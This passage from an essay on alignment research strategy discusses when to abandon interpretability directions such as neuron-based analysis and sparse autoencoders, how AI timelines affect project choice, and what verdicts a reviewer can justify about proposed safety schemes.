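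Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output is the same in two contexts that seem unrelated.

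Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and readable neurons do not yet explain a whole model. It may also have been reasonable for researchers to move away from neurons at the time, since part of the improvement comes from tools and network designs that did not exist then. But they could have retested their reasons sooner. A team that stops should record which observations persuaded it, so that someone can repeat them when the tools improve.

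Weak comparisons keep researchers working on a direction too long. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looked better than they were when researchers compared them with poor alternatives or measured only how well they reconstructed activations. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

No rule avoids both abandoning workable directions and continuing unworkable ones. Suppose a workable direction has a 50% chance of producing a clear sign of progress in any year, and an unworkable one has a 10% chance of producing a misleading sign. A funder runs a trial and stops the work if no sign appears.

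| Length of trial | Workable directions stopped | Empty directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 10% |
| 2 years | 25% | 19% |
| 3 years | 13% | 27% |

A longer trial makes a funder less likely to abandon a good direction but more likely to continue a bad one. If powerful AI is ten years away, a three-year trial leaves seven years for something else, and somebody can revive a direction that the funder stopped by mistake. If it is four years away, the trial leaves one year, and a revival will probably come too late. Both errors therefore do more harm when time is short.

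A high chance that powerful AI will arrive soon does not always favor quick projects. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it arrives in three years and a 40% chance that it takes more than ten. A project that needs eight years and then has a 30% chance of success has a 12% chance of succeeding in time. A two-year project with a 10% chance of success has a 10% chance. The slow project is slightly better, unless most researchers already work on slow projects or the person judging it has overestimated the 30%.

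AI could also do eight years' work in less time. Resolution is betting heavily on this, because proofs and experiments give people two ways to catch an AI's mistakes. But it isn't confident that automation will work in time, since choosing what to prove takes judgment that current models lack, and some of their mistakes are very hard to notice. A team that relies on faster research should therefore include a deadline for the speedup in its stopping rule.

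### Verdicts a reviewer can write

A reviewer should choose the strongest verdict the evidence supports and no stronger one.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This scheme fails in this case. | A described case with a clearly bad result, and a list of what else has to be true |
| This scheme fails too often to rely on. | An estimate of how often the case arises and how much failure the users can tolerate |
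| The known repairs fail too. | A case against each repair, including the best one its supporters can offer |
| Schemes with property P probably share an obstacle. | A counterexample, written in advance, that defeats several new and different schemes |
| This direction is a poor use of the next year. | A comparison with particular alternatives, including the chance of success in time and the value of success |
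| No scheme with property P can meet requirement R. | A proof with exact definitions of P and R, its assumptions, and a check that real schemes have P |

The verdict on whether to work on a direction for the next year does not depend on the verdicts above. A reviewer can decide against the direction without any counterexamples if another is clearly better, and can decide to continue after twenty counterexamples if the alternatives are worse. The verdict is also specific to a team. Anthropic has models to monitor and incidents to investigate, so its reasons for no longer pursuing full explanation don't automatically apply to a university group.

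By March 2025, there was evidence that detectors built from the SAEs tested handled new jailbreaks worse than linear probes did on the task studied. Combined with results from other groups, this was enough to conclude that basic SAE research was probably a poor use of the DeepMind team's next year. It was not enough to conclude that SAEs cannot find a model's concepts.

The table leaves out "this direction is doomed", which a critic can predict but not prove. A reviewer who believes it can still give a probability and a date, such as "I give this direction a 5% chance of producing a usable scheme by 2030", and say what result would raise that probability.
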